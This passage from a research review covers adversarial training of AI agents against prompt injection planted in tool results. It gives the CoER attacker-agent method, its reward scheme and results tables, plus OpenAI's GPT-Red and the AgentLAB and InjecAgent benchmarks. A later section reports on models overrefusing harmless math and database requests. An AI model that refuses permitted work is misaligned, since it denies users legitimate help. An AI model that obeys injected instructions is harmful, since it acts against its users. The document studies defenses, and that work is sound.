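The attacker plants text in tool results as the agent works. If the agent ignores the first injection, the attacker can see what the agent did and write the next one accordingly. The training has three stages:

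1. The attacker learns from 3,995 successful attacks that stronger models carried out.
2. The attacker and the agent train against each other with reinforcement learning. Some matches use earlier versions of the opponent, so the agent keeps practicing against old attacks. The agent earns 1 point for completing the user's task safely, loses 0.2 for resisting the attack but failing the task, and loses 1 if the attack works.
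3. Saved attackers challenge two stronger models. The agent then learns from 5,760 runs in which those models completed the task safely. About 15 percent of these runs had no attack.

The small penalty in the second stage discourages the agent from staying safe by doing nothing. The main results came from seven groups of tasks, such as banking and shopping:

| Training | Fixed attacks that worked | Adaptive attacks that worked | Tasks completed safely under adaptive attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
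|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% | 77.9% |
| Fixed templates only | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% | 75.6% |
| Training together, without the final stage | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% | 79.2% |
| All three stages | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% | 80.5% |

Training on fixed templates removed more than half of the successful fixed attacks but only a quarter of the adaptive ones. A developer who tested only the fixed attacks would have overestimated how well the repair worked.

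Training the two models together didn't do much better by itself. Most of the improvement came from the final stage, in which the agent copied stronger models. To test whether the evolved attacks mattered in that stage, Zhang and colleagues ran it with two sets of demonstrations, one collected under fixed attacks and the other under evolved attacks. The number of demonstrations, the teachers and the amount of training were the same for both.

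| Agent at the start of the final stage | Adaptive attacks that worked after fixed-attack demonstrations | Adaptive attacks that worked after evolved-attack demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Trained together with the attacker | 9.0% | 0.25% |

Evolved attacks were therefore better training material regardless of which agent the researchers started with. This comparison is more informative than the headline drop from 41.3 to 0.2 percent, which also includes the effect of copying stronger models.

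### Unseen attacks and ordinary tasks

The attacker in CoER's main test came from the same training process as the agent. Tests with attacks from elsewhere are closer to a held-out set:

| Test | Untrained | Trained together | All three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLAB, with GPT-5.4 as the attacker | 37.4% | 15.8% | 14.1% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 7.5% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| InjecAgent, attacks with an added override instruction | 22.7% | 17.4% | 2.0% |

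The 14.1 percent on AgentLAB shows that the agent is still vulnerable to an attacker it hasn't trained against. The final stage also helped least on AgentLAB, even though it nearly eliminated successful attacks in the main test. It may have taught the agent to resist the attackers it trained against more than attacks in general. The agent resisted nearly all of InjecAgent's attacks, which were also absent from its training, but those are fixed texts that can't adapt.

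Repeated attempts also raised the success rate. When four saved attackers each tried every case twice, at least one attempt worked on 5.0 percent of cases. In another test, the researchers froze the finished agent and kept training the attacker against it. The attacker's success rate never rose above 0.6 percent. This is encouraging, but the attacker was built on the same small model as the agent.

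In a separate evaluation on 157 tasks without attacks, the agent completed 80.9 percent both before and after training, but it did worse on some kinds of tasks. It went from completing 15 of 16 banking tasks to 11, and from 17 of 20 travel tasks to 15. Gains in shopping and software tasks made up the difference. These groups are small and the numbers come from one training run, so the exact changes are uncertain. A bank would still want to test the agent on its own tasks before using it.

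OpenAI uses a related method at a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that trains against a range of defending models and then supplies attacks for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports six times fewer failures on its hardest direct prompt-injection benchmark, and The Hacker News (2026) gives the comparison model as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier. The two models probably differ in other ways, so the attacker may not account for the whole gain. According to *GPT-Red*, the attacker has had less training on multi-turn attacks, which CoER emphasizes.

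Automated attacks can also lead to repairs after release. OpenAI says it made a security update to its Atlas web browser after finding a new class of prompt injections through internal automated testing.

### Minimized or full attacks as training data

No published study seems to compare training on minimized attacks with training on full ones. Goel and colleagues trained on complete prompts, and CoER's attackers wrote full injections.

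The closest evidence is about refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model trained to refuse harmful requests can learn to associate refusal with the harmless parts of those requests, such as an ordinary phrase asking for help. To find these parts, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest. The remaining text is more like what a minimizer removes than what it keeps.

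They then used these harmless remainders to create 248 training examples with helpful answers, and compared them with about 22,000 general-purpose examples. Both training sets also included the harmful requests paired with refusals. The table gives results for a version of Llama 3 without safety training.

| Measure | Before training | General examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of school math problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
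| Refusals of database questions | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Refusals of harmless requests in JailbreakBench | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Harmful requests answered, across three tests | 80–86% | 0–1.4% | 2.1–8.0% |

The matched examples greatly reduced overrefusal with about one percent as much harmless data, but the model answered a few more harmful requests. It still refused far more of the harmless JailbreakBench requests than before training. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by looking for set phrases, so the rates are approximate.

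Minimized attacks may be better training data because they remove false clues. An agent trained on a full attack email with six irrelevant sentences about invoices may learn to distrust invoices. However, real attacks contain irrelevant text, and an agent trained only on two-sentence injections may miss the same instructions in a long email. The training might also fix only weaknesses specific to the model on which the attacks were minimized.

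To compare full and minimized attacks directly, researchers could start with a few hundred confirmed attacks and train three copies of the same agent, one on the full attacks, one on the minimized versions and one on a mixture. Each copy would get the same number of examples and the same harmless emails. The researchers would then test all three on held-out attacks, both full and minimized, on ordinary tasks and against a new search for attacks. They would also have to count the agent runs used for minimization, because those runs could have been used to find more attacks.
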